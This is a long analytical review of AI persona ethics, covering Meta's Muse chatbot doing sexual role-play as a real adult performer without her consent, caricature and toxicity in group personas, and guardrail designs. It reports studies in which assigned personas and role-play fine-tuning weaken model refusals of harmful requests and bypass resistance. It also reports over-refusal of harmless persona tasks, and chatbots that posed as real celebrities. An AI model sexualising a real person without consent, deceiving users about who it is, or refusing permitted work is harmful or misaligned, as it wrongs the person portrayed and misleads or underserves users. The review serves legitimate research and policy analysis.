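Some evidence suggests that users care whether the person exists. *Deepfake Technology and Gender-Based Violence*, a review of research, describes an experiment in which 27 women and 30 men viewed genuine photographs of models in lingerie or swimwear. The researchers told them that some pictures showed real people and others were artificial. Participants reported more arousal the more real they thought a picture was. The experiment used photographs of strangers, so it doesn't show how much a fan would care that a written character was Vanniall. But if fans respond the same way, a look-alike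 is attractive partly because the user doesn't believe the label.

### What Meta permits

Meta deliberately allows Muse to write sexual messages. In October 2026, WIRED reporter Reece Rogers got Muse to send him some, and Meta defended the result. According to PCWPlus' *A Muse-zal lehet lucskos témákról is beszélgetni*, a Hungarian account of the episode, Meta replied that Muse allows adult conversation because it is for people aged 18 and over, that the conversations run on private servers only the user can reach, and that Muse does not block legal adult behaviour. By contrast, OpenAI's competing agent, Dots, does not allow such conversations, and xAI's Grok tries to steer users away from them.

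Respect for adults' choices is a good reason to let them have sexual conversations with an invented character. It doesn't justify sexual role-play as Vanniall, because she is a real person and a fan can't make that choice for her. Meta's statement covers only the fan's wishes.

The Taiwanese news report *Muse成人對話引爭議，Meta區分私密聊天與社群推廣* (林, 2026) describes a version of Muse's terms, dated 8 September 2026, that bans intimate imagery made or shared without consent. "Imagery" ordinarily means pictures, as it does in many statutes on intimate images, so a nude picture of Vanniall would break this rule but a written sexual scene probably would not. The terms also forbid violating other people's privacy, and Meta could apply that rule to text.

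Meta has been less careful about consent elsewhere. Axios' *Meta's new AI image maker draws fire over consent* (2026) reports that in July the company launched a tool that let people put any adult with a public Instagram account into an AI-generated picture. Account holders had to opt out to prevent this, and Meta did not notify them when someone used their likeness. The standard in Muse's second refusal was much higher, since even a career in adult entertainment did not count as a substitute for consent.

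Human performers face stricter rules than Muse does. *Meta autorise son IA à envoyer des sextos* (Loupia, 2026) reports that adult creators complain of a double standard because Meta repeatedly restricts their Instagram accounts. Meta's rules for its social networks limit offers of sexual services, requests for sexual content and detailed descriptions of sexual acts. Meta spokesperson Tracy Clayton answered that a private conversation between an adult and an AI differs from promoting a service on a social network (林).

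Clayton has a point that a post can reach people who never asked to see it, including teenagers, while a Muse user has to start the conversation. This answers a performer who wants to post the sort of thing that Muse writes in private, but it is a much weaker answer to Vanniall, who also objects that Meta's private product supplied a sexual version of her. Meta limits how she can advertise herself and then offers her fans a free substitute that she doesn't control. Cole adds that Meta has restricted Vanniall's accounts more than ever since she spoke out, though the timing alone doesn't show retaliation.

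### Why the case turns on consent

The main objection to Muse playing Vanniall in a fan's sexual role-play is that she did not agree to it. Other objections are weaker here. A fan who asks for the role-play knows that a machine is replying, whereas Meta's celebrity chatbots of 2025 often claimed to be the real stars. The conversation can also stay private. Vanniall is an adult who sells sexual content under her own name, so a sexual portrayal would probably damage her reputation less than it would a schoolteacher's.

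Vanniall agreed to the conversation that Cole describes, because she ran it herself. She was both the user and the person being impersonated, so her test wronged nobody. It still matters because Muse could not have identified who was typing and would presumably have written the same scene for a fan.

Labels do not help here. Mahr (2026), in *Sexualized deepfakes as a socio‑technical continuation of gendered power*, argues that the central harm of deepfake pornography is making and circulating sexual images of people without their consent, and that deceiving viewers matters less. But Mahr is writing about images that circulate, and a private text conversation may never be shared. It is much harder to settle whether creating such a conversation is wrong in itself.

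### The argument against private role-play

People who think that it is wrong usually rely on some combination of these claims:

1. **Consent:** Sexual use of a person's identity requires her agreement, and she has not given it.
2. **Objectification:** The role-play treats her as a thing for the user's pleasure, with no wishes of her own.
3. **Spread:** A conversation that starts out private may not stay private.
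4. **Rehearsal:** A user whose persona never refuses is practising how to ignore refusal.

The claim about consent needs some support, because people gossip about colleagues, write unauthorised biographies and imagine arguments with relatives, all without asking the people involved. In *Deepfakes, Pornography, and Consent*, Benn asks on what grounds people can object to the making of deepfake pornography that uses their images. Benn argues that making pornography can wrong the person it shows even if nobody sexually abused that person in the process, and uses deepfakes of children as an example. Few people would say that such a picture does the child no wrong merely because nobody touched her to make it.

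If making a sexual picture of someone can wrong them, then a person can be wronged without physical contact, and perhaps without an audience. It is less clear how far this applies to text, because Muse's scene used Vanniall's identity but words don't show her body in the way a picture appears to. In both cases, though, someone has turned her into sexual material at a stranger's request, and she could reasonably object to that.

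Räsänen (2026), in *OnlyFans and Deep Fake Porn*, argues that people who accept online sex work can't consistently judge pornographic deepfakes to be worse than other deepfakes. If selling sexual content is a job like any other, it isn't obvious why a fake sexual scene should be worse than a fake shampoo advertisement. Vanniall can still object to both, whatever her profession, because both use a person without permission. She also has reasons to mind the sexual scene more that don't depend on sex being special. It competes with what she sells, and it gives people who may seek her out at conventions a false idea of how she treats fans.

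The objectification claim has more to do with the fan than with Vanniall. A persona that accepts everything leaves out the most important fact about a real person in that situation, that she can say no. But every fictional character does what its author wants, and a machine that writes "yes" overrules no actual decision of hers. The fan does reveal that he wants the character to be her and also wants her wishes not to count. That attitude is a good reason to think badly of him, but a weaker basis for saying that he has injured her, unless it affects how he behaves when they meet.

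Meta's private servers reduce the risk that a sexual chat will spread, but do not remove it. According to PCWPlus, Calli Schroeder of the Electronic Privacy Information Center, an American campaign group, called Muse's sexual chats a security nightmare because anyone who broke into an account could use them for blackmail. Schroeder was worried about the user, but a leak would also expose the target. The user can also copy the conversation himself. A chat transcript is less vivid than a video, but people can easily pass off typed words as somebody's real messages, and Vanniall would then have to prove that she never sent them. The risk of spread makes careless role-play worse, but it may be very small if the user deletes the conversation at once.

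The rehearsal alarmed Vanniall most. Her imaginary fan had said he wanted to learn how to talk to women, and the persona taught him that a woman at work would welcome sex in public. *Beyond Her* (Deng, Xie and colleagues, 2026) lists "social rehearsal" among the uses of role-play companions, along with companionship and storytelling. The researchers also followed 102 users for two weeks and found that depressed, lonely or anxious users often felt better while chatting, but that some had worse depressive symptoms after they stopped.

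That study tracked people's moods and what they said to the characters, but not how they treated anyone offline. The characters were also modelled on popular ones from Character.AI, not on people the users might meet. The study therefore can't show whether a fan who practises with a compliant persona is more likely to grab a performer's arm. This is plausible, especially for someone who asks a chatbot for advice because he doesn't know how to behave. A company that recommends chatbots for practising difficult conversations accepts that users learn from them, so it would struggle to argue that users learn nothing from bad conversations.

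The rehearsal claim also applies to invented women, since a fan could learn the same lesson from a character who resembles nobody. A persona of Vanniall that refused politely and then threatened to call security could answer this claim by teaching a better lesson, but it would still use her without asking. Only the consent claim explains why Vanniall in particular has a complaint about a conversation that stays private and changes nobody's behaviour.

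### Is it any different from a fantasy?

Most people accept that an adult may have a sexual fantasy about someone without asking first. Carl Öhman, a philosopher who was then a doctoral student at the Oxford Internet Institute, used this to raise a problem about deepfakes, which Malbas (2019), in *Introducing the Pervert's Dilemma*, interviewed him about. Öhman's "pervert's dilemma", published in a journal in 2020, consists of three claims that each seem right but can't all be true:

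- Making a pornographic deepfake of someone without consent is wrong.
- Having a private sexual fantasy about someone without consent is normally acceptable.
- If the person can never find out and nobody can share the deepfake, it does not differ from the fantasy in any way that matters morally.

The dilemma is about video, but it is at least as hard to resolve for text. A written scene is closer to a daydream than a realistic film is, so anyone who excuses the daydream has less basis for objecting to the written scene.

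Öhman's solution is to judge the practice as a whole. A deepfake that nobody else will ever see is no worse than a fantasy when considered alone, but deepfakes together help to reduce women to sexual objects in a way that private fantasies normally do not. This is why a pornographic fake of the actress Jennifer Lawrence seems worse than one of George W. Bush. The solution fits the fact that most of the people in such videos are women. But it bases Vanniall's complaint on her membership of a group, so a male performer whom Muse treated the same way would have less to complain about. It also gives the individual user an easy excuse, because one more private conversation makes almost no difference to the position of women.

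Another reply starts from a person's interest in controlling how others know her. Publishing a false sexual portrayal interferes with that interest, because people may see her differently even if they know it is fake. A user who keeps the portrayal to himself does not interfere in the same way, although it may affect how he treats her. On this view, private role-play is worrying but not necessarily wrong in itself, which seems to match how many people feel.

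A third response is that the dilemma's conditions don't hold in practice. Muse's user is not alone with his thoughts, because Meta's computers generate half of the conversation. Vanniall also found out what her fans were doing, because some of them told her. These differences make real conversations riskier than Öhman's imaginary video, but they don't explain what would be wrong with a conversation that stayed secret.

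Meta's part in the conversation also matters because Muse supplies what the user would have to imagine in a fantasy. It writes Vanniall's lines, adds details from articles about her, and can surprise him. Suppose a man paid an actor to play his colleague in sexual text messages, and the actor studied her social media to imitate her accurately. Even if the man's fantasies were nobody else's business, the colleague could reasonably object to the actor's work, and even more strongly to an agency that offered the same service to everybody in the office. The comparison with fantasy is therefore a much better defence of Muse's user than of Meta. A company can decline to provide a sexual imitation of Vanniall without policing what anyone imagines.

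Defenders of sexual expression worry that objections like these will lead to bad laws. *Addressing deepfake porn doesn't require new criminal laws*, published by the Canadian privacy association FIPA, argues that sexual fantasy has social value even when it seems deviant, and that a false sexual depiction is not self-evidently sexual violence. This is a reasonable warning against imprisoning people for private fantasies. It has less force against a company's refusal to let its model play a named performer, because the user can still imagine her or ask for an invented character.

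### Stories about real people

Fans have long written erotic stories about singers and actors, and they often publish them online, where the subjects can read them. If that is acceptable, a private conversation with a model seems more acceptable. A novelist may also need to write about a real politician's sex life to make a point about power.

The comparison shows that sexual writing about a real person isn't always wrong, but it justifies Muse's role-play less than it seems to. A story usually describes its characters to a reader, whereas Muse's persona, like Meta's Swift chatbots, offered herself directly to the user. A story about a singer and her bandmate doesn't tell its readers that she wants to have sex with them. A fan waiting for her outside a venue is more likely to be misled by a conversation in which "she" said yes to him than by such a story. The scene also had no evident need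 for Vanniall's identity, except to satisfy someone who wanted her.

Some published fan fiction may be wrong for similar reasons. Its subjects have complained about it, and the age of the practice doesn't show that they agreed to it. But people can object more easily to a story they can find. Vanniall could ask a website to remove one, but she can't know which of her fans has a conversation with "her" on his phone.

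### How targets and the public judge sexual fakes

Nearly all the research on attitudes concerns pictures and video. In *There is nothing fake about the harm* (2026), people whom others had put into sexual deepfakes described damage to their emotional wellbeing, reputation, safety, employment and sense of identity. Some of their distress came from having to convince other people that the images were artificial. The study covered people who knew about the images and had suffered from them, so it can't show how often a fake causes such harm. Much of the damage depended on how realistic the images were and how quickly they spread, and a private text conversation is less realistic and spreads less quickly.

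The people who make such images tend to play down their actions. *Sexualized Deepfake Abuse* (2025) reports on interviews with perpetrators and victims, and explains the perpetrators' accounts partly through "techniques of neutralization", the excuses that let people break a rule without feeling guilty. These excuses suggest that some perpetrators knew others would disapprove. "It's only a fantasy" could be such an excuse or a sincere moral opinion, and Öhman's dilemma shows that the opinion isn't foolish.

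In *Deepfake Privacy* (2021), the American legal scholars Matthew Kugler and Carly Pace surveyed a representative sample of US adults, who saw pornographic deepfakes made without consent as extremely harmful and overwhelmingly wanted criminal penalties for their creators. Labelling the videos as fictional did not make them seem less wrong, although labels did help with non-sexual deepfakes. Describing Muse's Vanniall as "fictional" would therefore probably not have made it more acceptable to those respondents. They also distinguished between sexual and other deepfakes, which Räsänen considers inconsistent for anyone who accepts online sex work.

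For *Violation of My Body* (2024), Natalie Brigham, Miranda Wei and colleagues asked 315 Americans how they would feel about deepfakes of themselves made without their consent. The respondents strongly opposed creating them, particularly sexual ones, and opposed sharing them even more. Some were more tolerant of people who only sought such content out. Most people therefore seem to think that making a sexual fake is wrong even if it stays private, and that sharing it is worse. This is stricter than the view that only publication interferes with a person's identity.

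These surveys can't settle the moral question, since majorities have often condemned private sexual behaviour that harmed nobody. Respondents were also asked about realistic images, and they might see a typed conversation as closer to a daydream. Vanniall is one of the few targets who have described reading such a conversation about herself. She had hoped Muse would have more safeguards than services known for sexual content, but she called the results "way more terrifying than I expected".

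## Personas of social groups: toxicity, stereotype and caricature

Vanniall could read what Muse wrote in her name and object that she wasn't like that. When the persona is "a conservative" or "a nonbinary person", the model isn't copying a specific person, so no individual can make that objection. The harm comes from readers treating the reply as evidence about the group. The risk is greatest when such personas stand in for real people, such as when a company asks simulated customers what they would buy or a researcher tests a survey on simulated respondents. A distorted reply can then affect decisions about people who were never asked.

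A persona can distort a group without insulting it. When Cheng and colleagues asked GPT-4 for a nonbinary person's comment on cars, it wrote about custom paint jobs and gender-neutral design. A nonbinary driver might well say that, but a hundred such comments would suggest that nonbinary people think about little except their gender.

### Measuring caricature

For Cheng and colleagues, a caricature must exaggerate a persona's traits and make the persona easy to pick out, so they test for both. They begin with three sets of texts: the persona commenting on a topic, an unspecified "person" commenting on the same topic, and the persona commenting with no topic given.

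A classifier, a program that sorts items into categories, then learns from 80 per cent of the texts to tell the persona's comments on the topic from the unspecified person's. It sorts the remaining 20 per cent. If it does no better than guessing, which would be right half the time, the test stops there, because a persona that makes no detectable difference can't be a caricature.

If it does do better, the next step is to score exaggeration. Software finds the words that distinguish the persona's comments without a topic from the unspecified person's comments on the topic. For a nonbinary persona and cars, these might be "identity" on one side and "engine" on the other. The software represents words and texts as lists of numbers that reflect their meaning, and draws an axis from the average topic word to the average persona word. It then calculates how closely each text points along that axis,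 on a scale from −1 to 1. Higher values mean that the text leans towards the persona words. The final score is:

score = (s − t) / (p − t)

Here *s* is the average for the persona's comments on the topic, *t* is the average for the unspecified person's comments on the same topic, and *p* is the average for the persona's comments without a topic. Suppose *t* is −0.2 and *p* is 0.3. If the nonbinary persona's comments on cars average 0.1, the score is 0.3 / 0.5, or 0.6. This means the comments have moved 60 per cent of the way from an ordinary remark about cars to a remark about being nonbinary. An average of −0.1 would give a score of 0.2.

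In the forum experiment, Cheng and colleagues used the neutral persona "person" and 14 others defined by race or ethnicity, gender, politics or age. They chose 30 pairs of topics, each made up of a general topic and a more specific one, such as cars and overcoming a fear of driving. Half the pairs came from the how-to site WikiHow and half from ProCon.org, which lists controversial debates. GPT-4 wrote 100 comments for each combination of persona and topic. In a second experiment, the researchers interviewed the same personas using survey questions.

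The classifier identified every persona more often than chance, though it was least accurate for "man" and "woman" in the forum. Exaggeration in the forum was highest for the nonbinary, Black, Hispanic, Middle Eastern and conservative personas. In the interviews, the top five were the same except that the 80-year-old persona replaced the Black persona.

General topics produced more caricature than specific ones, and health produced the most. When the researchers wrote health topics at five levels of detail, caricature decreased as the topics became more specific. Uncontroversial topics also produced more caricature than controversial ones. A likely reason is that a topic like "health" gives the model less to write about than a narrow or disputed question does, so the model writes about the persona's identity instead.

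The caricature score misses some stereotypes. When given no topic, the "woman" persona praised her new vacuum cleaner and, unlike other personas, dwelt on housework, yet she scored low. The score measures how far comments on a topic lean towards the persona's typical words, but not whether those words are stereotypes. The baseline may also favour some personas, since English texts often use "person" as if it meant "man".

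A bigger limitation is that the test doesn't compare the model's text with text written by people. A human writer told that "a nonbinary person" posted a comment might also make the comment about gender, because there would otherwise be little reason to mention it. A high score therefore shows that a text leans towards identity, but not that it does so more than real comments would.

### Checking personas against real answers

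Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *When Synthetic Users Fail*, gave two Claude and two Llama models the demographic details of real people who had answered American and international surveys. They then calculated how much of the variation in the people's and the models' answers came from differences between groups. Political leaning explained about 1.5 per cent of the variation in confidence in banks among real Americans, but up to 67 per cent in the models' answers.

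The larger models exaggerated at least as much as the smallest one. When the researchers used the simulated answers to choose a campaign's target group, the choice was wrong in 50 to 72 per cent of cases. The models included Claude Sonnet 4.6, so the exaggeration that Cheng and colleagues found in GPT-4 is not limited to models from 2023.

Other evidence suggests that models sometimes respond too weakly to identity. *Readable, Faithful, Used* (2026) reports that replacing a persona's entire demographic identity moved one model's answers by less than 2 per cent of their error, and not reliably towards the new group's real opinions. Answers for racial groups were the least trustworthy. *Plausible Patients, Impossible Populations* (2026) found that models both understated and exaggerated racial differences among simulated mental-health patients. Population data showed a gap of 0.755 points between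 white and Asian people, while the models' gaps ranged from 0.403 to 1.736. Two other racial disparities disappeared in the simulations.

These results can all be true, because the models, questions and prompts differed. A model may also rely on one part of an identity and neglect the rest. In *Large language models simulate intersectional synthetic identities* (2026), eight models were given several traits at once, and their errors followed a single trait instead of a combination of traits. GPT-4o-mini gave political party the most weight on 12 of 15 topics, although the trait that matters most for real people varies by topic. A simulated Black Republican woman might therefore give answers that mainly reflect her party.

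### Persona collapse

A simulated survey needs hundreds of personas who differ from one another as real people do. In *The Chameleon's Limit*, Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) wrote 1,144 personas, each with 26 attributes such as age, religion and hobbies. Eight models took a 44-item personality test as each persona, and the researchers compared the results with answers from 2,058 Americans.

The real answers were spread out, but most models' answers clustered and left many kinds of people unrepresented, which Xiao and colleagues call persona collapse. CoSER-Llama-8B, a model trained for role-play, chose the middle option 83.7 per cent of the time. Adding more personas barely helped, and further training on role-play made the answers less varied. The problem also depended on the task, since CoSER-Llama-8B gave some of the most varied answers to moral dilemmas.

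When the personas introduced themselves in writing, they stated their gender 89 per cent of the time and their country 86 per cent, but their social class only 23 per cent. The keyword search used to count these mentions would have missed personas who conveyed class by describing a job or a neighbourhood. Still, a public simulated this way would look diverse in gender and nationality but reveal little about class.

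The models that followed their personas most closely also exaggerated them. Each profile set each personality trait to high, neutral or low. Xiao and colleagues measured the distance between "high" and "low" personas with Cohen's *d*, which divides the gap between two groups' averages by the typical spread within them. Every model that followed the profiles closely had a *d* above 6. The researchers note that psychologists consider 2 huge, but that standard is for ordinary groups, such as men and women. If a trait follows a bell curve, the top and bottom thirds of real people differ by a *d* of about 4. The exaggeration is therefore smaller than the comparison with 2 suggests, though Qwen3-32B's 13.7 is far beyond what one would expect from people.

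The experiment did not include GPT, Claude or Gemini models. Its human answers came only from the United States, while the personas came from several countries, so some of the differences could reflect nationality.

### Toxicity under an assigned persona

Early research on personas focused more on abuse than on sameness. In *Toxicity in CHATGPT*, Deshpande, Murahari and colleagues (2023) gave 90 personas to the version of GPT-3.5 behind ChatGPT in March 2023. Sixty-nine were public or historical figures, 12 were common names from six countries, and nine were simple characters such as "a bad person". The researchers asked each persona to comment on countries, religions, races, professions and other subjects. An automated tool rated how rude or disrespectful each reply was, from 0 to 1, and they kept the highest rating from five attempts.

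| Persona | Average toxicity |
|---|---|
| None | 0.11 |
| A good person | 0.06 |
| A bad person | 0.62 |
| Dictators | 0.40 |
| Journalists | 0.29 |
| Sportspeople | 0.24 |
| Businesspeople | 0.15 |

The most toxic persona, "a terrible person", scored 0.64, nearly six times the score with no persona. These scores are for the worst of five replies to prompts that mostly asked for something bad, so they overstate what an ordinary user would have seen. The neutral prompt "Say something about" produced an average score of 0.17, but more than 8 per cent of replies to it scored above 0.5, so some users would have received abuse without asking for it.

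Social groups were mostly the targets of the insults, and the speaker was usually a named individual. The experiment therefore shows that a persona can make a model abusive about groups, and can make it use slurs while speaking as someone like Muhammad Ali. It shows little about how a model behaves when it speaks as a member of a group.

The effect persists in models newer than GPT-3.5. Liu, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Chinese Large Language Models*, adapted the experiment for four Chinese models and collected more than 1.4 million texts about 240 social groups. Playing "a nasty person" made DeepSeek-V3 more than ten times as toxic as usual under some prompts. Tencent's Hunyuan, which refused far more requests, rarely exceeded 1.3 times its usual toxicity, even with strongly negative personas. Baidu's Ernie showed the largest increase, more than 40-fold, but mainly because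 its usual toxicity was close to zero. The developer's safety training evidently makes a large difference.

*On the Trustworthiness of Generative Foundation Models* (2025) reports low toxicity for most models in a general test. This offers little reassurance about models with personas, because GPT-3.5 also scored low until it was given one. In *Do LLM Agents Mirror Socio-Cognitive Effects in Power-Asymmetric Conversations?*, Vijjini, Manjunath and Chaturvedi (2026) tested the newer GPT-5 with personas of different professional rank. It complied with 7.4 per cent of unsafe requests from a higher-ranking persona and 5.2 per cent from a lower-ranking one. The gap is small, and the experiment tested obedience rather than abuse.

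None of these studies measures sexualised stereotypes of groups. A toxicity score is a poor substitute, because a companion character written as a submissive Asian woman could always be polite. The caricature score might show that her replies leaned towards her identity, but it would not distinguish a sexual stereotype from talk about food. There is therefore too little evidence to say how often models produce such characters unprompted. Even if they are rare, they are objectionable because a user could learn to expect the same behaviour from real women.

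### Personas that models decline to play

A model can avoid stereotyping a group by refusing to speak as one of its members. In *No for Some, Yes for Others*, Plaza-del-Arco, Röttger and colleagues (2025) asked 16 openly available models to do harmless tasks, such as rating how offensive a text was, while playing one of 15 personas. The models refused most often as a Black person (14.67 per cent) and a white person (12.34 per cent). The rates were about 8 per cent for transgender and Muslim personas, and between 4 and 5 per cent for "man" and "woman". The high rate for white personas suggests that naming any race can set off a refusal.

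A few models accounted for most of the refusals. One version of Llama 2 refused 87 per cent of the requests to rate offensiveness, whereas the newest Llama and Qwen models refused almost none. But Google's Gemma 2 refused more than its predecessor. Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues conclude that earlier research overestimated the effect of personas, and that the choice of model and task matters more.

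Some newer models still refuse certain personas. In Xiao and colleagues' experiment, a 2026 role-play model called HER-32B sometimes declined to introduce itself as a person with an intellectual disability, citing policies against stereotyping vulnerable groups. It also rejected a neurotic, disagreeable accountant with no education as "contradictory". The missing education is a fair objection, but rejecting an accountant for being neurotic is itself stereotyping. Liu and colleagues found that the Chinese models they tested refused female personas more often than male ones wherever the difference was statistically significant.

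### What a ban would cost

Cheng and colleagues suggest that people might agree never to simulate certain personas. But their own results would put nonbinary, Black and Hispanic people near the top of the list, so a ban would prevent some stereotypes by leaving those groups out of simulations.

In surveys, that loss may be smaller than it seems, because a wrong answer attributed to a group doesn't represent that group. *Readable, Faithful, Used* cautions against using simulated group opinions for anything close to policy. A council can ask disabled residents what they think of a bus route instead of simulating their answers.

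Banning only the marginalised personas would be worse than giving up simulated surveys altogether. Suppose a council simulates 1,000 residents and the model refuses to simulate the 80 who are disabled. The results describe only the other 920, but unless somebody counts the refusals, the council will mistake those results for the opinion of the whole town.

Models also produce unrepresentative samples of people when the prompt leaves out demographic details. *Generating the Modal Worker* (2025) compared the workers that models invented for 41 occupations with US employment statistics. The models produced too few Black and white workers and too many Hispanic and Asian ones, and often exaggerated existing imbalances.

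A ban would do more damage to fiction, because asking real people can't replace inventing a character. A novelist could get help drafting dialogue for a man but not for his nonbinary sister, and a video game could lose its disabled villagers. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) documents a related problem, in which demographic words alone can trigger refusals of harmless prompts and so restrict legitimate discussion of the groups concerned. Novelists can also recognise a caricature and rewrite it. People who run simulated surveys are less able to do this because they usually don't know the real answer.

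Changing the prompt can achieve some of what a ban is meant to do. Lutz, Sen and colleagues (2025), in *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)*, tested nine ways of describing a persona on five open models. Direct instructions such as "You are a Hispanic woman" produced more stereotyped language than giving the same details as interview answers or using a name such as "Ms. Garcia". The interview format and the names also brought survey answers closer to those of real people. Without that second result, the less stereotyped language could mean that the models had simply ignored the persona.

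The improvement was only partial. Across all the prompts, nonbinary, Hispanic and Middle Eastern personas were still the most stereotyped, much as they had been with GPT-4 in 2023. Although every prompt was in English, up to 10.5 per cent of the Hispanic personas' texts were not, compared with at most 0.8 per cent for other ethnic groups. Names are also of limited use, because a surname can suggest ethnicity and a title can suggest gender, but neither indicates that someone is disabled or conservative.

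## Guardrail designs and how well they work

A guardrail is any measure that prevents, limits or reveals a use of a persona. Rewording a prompt helps an operator who wants a fairer persona, but it won't stop one who wants a sexual chatbot of a former girlfriend, so companies also need guardrails that don't depend on the operator's goodwill. Some guardrails act before a character exists and others only after a complaint, and much of their success depends on the information available at that point.

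### Blocking names and photographs

A company can first block a persona when someone fills in the form to create it. A blocklist rejects forbidden terms or names typed into the form. Software can also compare an uploaded photograph with stored pictures of known people. These checks are cheap to run and take effect before anyone has talked to the character.

Character.AI's form for creating chatbots has a filter of this kind. *Caught in a Mafia Romance* (2026), a study of role-play on the platform, confirmed that a basic keyword check screens out slurs and profanity, but it also found a chatbot described as a "pedophile", which the researchers reported. The check also has little information about each character, because creators have to fill in only a name and a greeting, and many put several characters, such as a family or a school class, into one chatbot.

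A list of blocked names protects only the people on it, and Character.AI's list did not stop a chatbot of Jennifer Crecente. Adding her name afterwards would also block other women who share it. A photograph identifies a person better, but the company needs a picture of that person for comparison, and someone who has never used the platform may not want to supply one. Neither check helps when a user sets up a persona without filling in a form. Muse, for example, played Vanniall because a user asked it to in an ordinary chat.

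### Why most of a good filter's flags can be wrong

A more advanced filter could read every field and estimate whether a character is abusive. It would still wrongly flag many characters, because most new characters are harmless. In an invented example, users create 1,000,000 characters, of which 1 per cent are abusive. A filter that catches 95 per cent of the abusive characters and wrongly flags 2 per cent of the rest would flag 9,500 abusive characters and 19,800 harmless ones.

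| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abusive | 9,500 | 500 | 10,000 |
| Harmless | 19,800 | 970,200 | 990,000 |
| Total | 29,300 | 970,700 | 1,000,000 |

Only 9,500 of the 29,300 flags, about 32 per cent, are correct. Deleting every flagged character would remove about two harmless characters for each abusive one and leave 500 abusive ones in place. Reviewing each flag for one minute would take staff almost 490 hours. In 2025, Character.AI's users were making characters fast enough to reach a million within days.

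Catching more of the abusive characters barely raises the share of flags that are correct. If the filter caught 99 per cent of them, about 33 per cent of its flags would be correct. Reducing the share of harmless characters it wrongly flags from 2 per cent to 0.2 per cent would raise that figure to 83 per cent. If only one character in a thousand were abusive, fewer than 5 per cent of the original filter's flags would be correct.

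A second check on the flagged characters can reduce false flags. If it had the same error rates as the first and made its mistakes independently, it would confirm 9,025 abusive characters and 396 harmless ones, so 96 per cent of the confirmed flags would be correct. However, the platform would miss 975 abusive characters instead of 500. Real checks often make the same mistakes as each other, so the gain would usually be smaller.

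### Asking the target

A filter that recognises a real person can't determine whether she agreed to the persona. A company can ask for her permission first (opt-in) or allow the persona unless she objects (opt-out). The difference matters most for people who never hear of the product, because only an opt-out policy would allow personas of them.

Meta tried an opt-out system in July 2026 with its picture tool, Muse Image, where users chose a person by tagging an Instagram account. Axios reported that the actors' union SAG-AFTRA told its members to opt out, while the talent agency CAA wanted "clear, documented consent" before anyone used a person's likeness. Meta replied that the tool had protections against violent, sexual and defamatory images of real people. This didn't address the objection about consent, since someone can object to appearing in a stranger's holiday picture even if the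 picture is decent.

Meta launched the feature on 7 July and withdrew it on 10 July. In an update to *Introducing Muse Image* (2026), the company said it had meant to give people control over the use of their public content, but that the feature had "missed the mark". *Meta scraps AI image feature days after launch following privacy backlash* (Bueno Rebolledo and Dey, Reuters) describes widespread criticism over privacy before the reversal.

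An opt-out gives control only to people who know about it, and they may use it too late. According to a machine-written summary in OECD's *Meta's AI Uses Instagram Photos Without Explicit Consent, Raising Privacy Concerns* (2026), withdrawing consent did not remove images that users had already made.

Opt-in avoids these problems, but it rules out personas of people who wouldn't mind but never reply, and of politicians who would refuse any satire. It is also harder to apply to text. When a user tagged an account, Meta knew exactly whose likeness they wanted, but a typed name may belong to hundreds of people. The company would have to work out which one the persona portrays, then confirm that whoever gives permission is that person.

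Permission may also have limits. CAA wanted creators to be able to restrict and monitor how others use their likeness. The actors who licensed their voices to Meta had a restriction on sexual content, but Meta's chatbots still used those voices in sexual content. A record of consent is therefore useful only if the product enforces its terms during the conversation.

Copies built from private messages raise questions of consent for both people in the conversation. Wellyanto and colleagues report that in August 2026 OpenAI released a plugin that let ChatGPT read, search and send a user's Apple Messages. The other person in each conversation was not notified and could not opt out. The researchers argue that messaging platforms should handle consent, because a platform can notify the other person, respect a refusal for a particular conversation and cut off access later.

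The plugin also showed a weakness in this proposal, because it read a copy of the messages on the user's computer, where the platform could not enforce anyone's refusal. Wellyanto and colleagues regard notice as the minimum and leave open whether access should be opt-in or opt-out. Opt-in would protect correspondents better, but nobody can ask everyone in a ten-year-old archive for permission, and some of them will have died.

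### Refusals learned in training

Developers can train a model to decline certain requests by giving it examples of good refusals or by rewarding it for refusing. The resulting behaviour is part of the model, so it carries over to every product that uses it. The model can take into account the whole conversation and any instructions from the operator, but it cannot independently check whether a singer signed a contract.

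Personas can weaken these refusals. *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (2026) tested models on a classic psychology experiment about sharing rewards between arbitrary groups, and found that each of the two personas it tried sharply reduced refusals. The task was harmless, so answering it more often may have been an improvement.

In *Persistent Personas?*, Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues (2025) gave seven models the roles of eight fictional characters, including a vampire and the computer HAL 9000. They tested the models on pairs of similar-sounding harmful and harmless requests, such as how to kill a neighbour and how to "kill" (stop) a Python script. At the start of a conversation, the personas made models follow more of the harmful requests and refuse more of the harmless ones. The models had become worse at telling the two apart, so making them more cautious overall would have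 corrected only the first error.

Training a model to play a character can have a larger effect. In *Beware of Your Po!*, Zhao, Hu and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Llama 3 8B separately for 95 characters and tested each version on harmful requests. The average refusal rate fell from 98.46 to 74.78 per cent. It fell further for more villainous characters, but even the model playing Po, the amiable hero of *Kung Fu Panda*, responded jokingly to a request it should have declined.

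Zhao and colleagues then developed SaRFT, a training method meant to preserve both the character and the refusals. It gives each example in the training data two scores:

role score = log(P_role / P_original)

unsafe score = log(P_unsafe / P_original)

*P_original* is the probability that the original model would write the example's reply. *P_role* is the probability when the model has a prompt describing the character, and *P_unsafe* is the probability when that prompt also contains unsafe instructions. If the character prompt makes a reply twice as likely and the unsafe prompt makes it three times as likely, the scores are about 0.69 and 1.10. SaRFT treats this example as risky because the unsafe score is higher.

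The model still learns the character from all the examples. On the risky ones, however, training also penalises it for moving away from its original behaviour. Zhao and colleagues tested the method on ten characters and three models, with the following average refusal rates across three collections of harmful requests:

| Model | Before role-play training | After ordinary role-play training | After SaRFT |
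|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 95.1% | 73.0% | 87.1% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 94.3% | 81.3% | 92.0% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 98.1% | 91.4% | 95.2% |

SaRFT recovered more than half of the lost refusals in each model, and role-play scores were almost the same as after ordinary training. It helped less against deliberate attempts to bypass refusals. Llama 3 resisted 78.8 per cent of these before role-play training, 46.1 per cent after ordinary training and 62.5 per cent after SaRFT. The table covers only harmful requests, so it can't show whether SaRFT also made the models refuse harmless ones.

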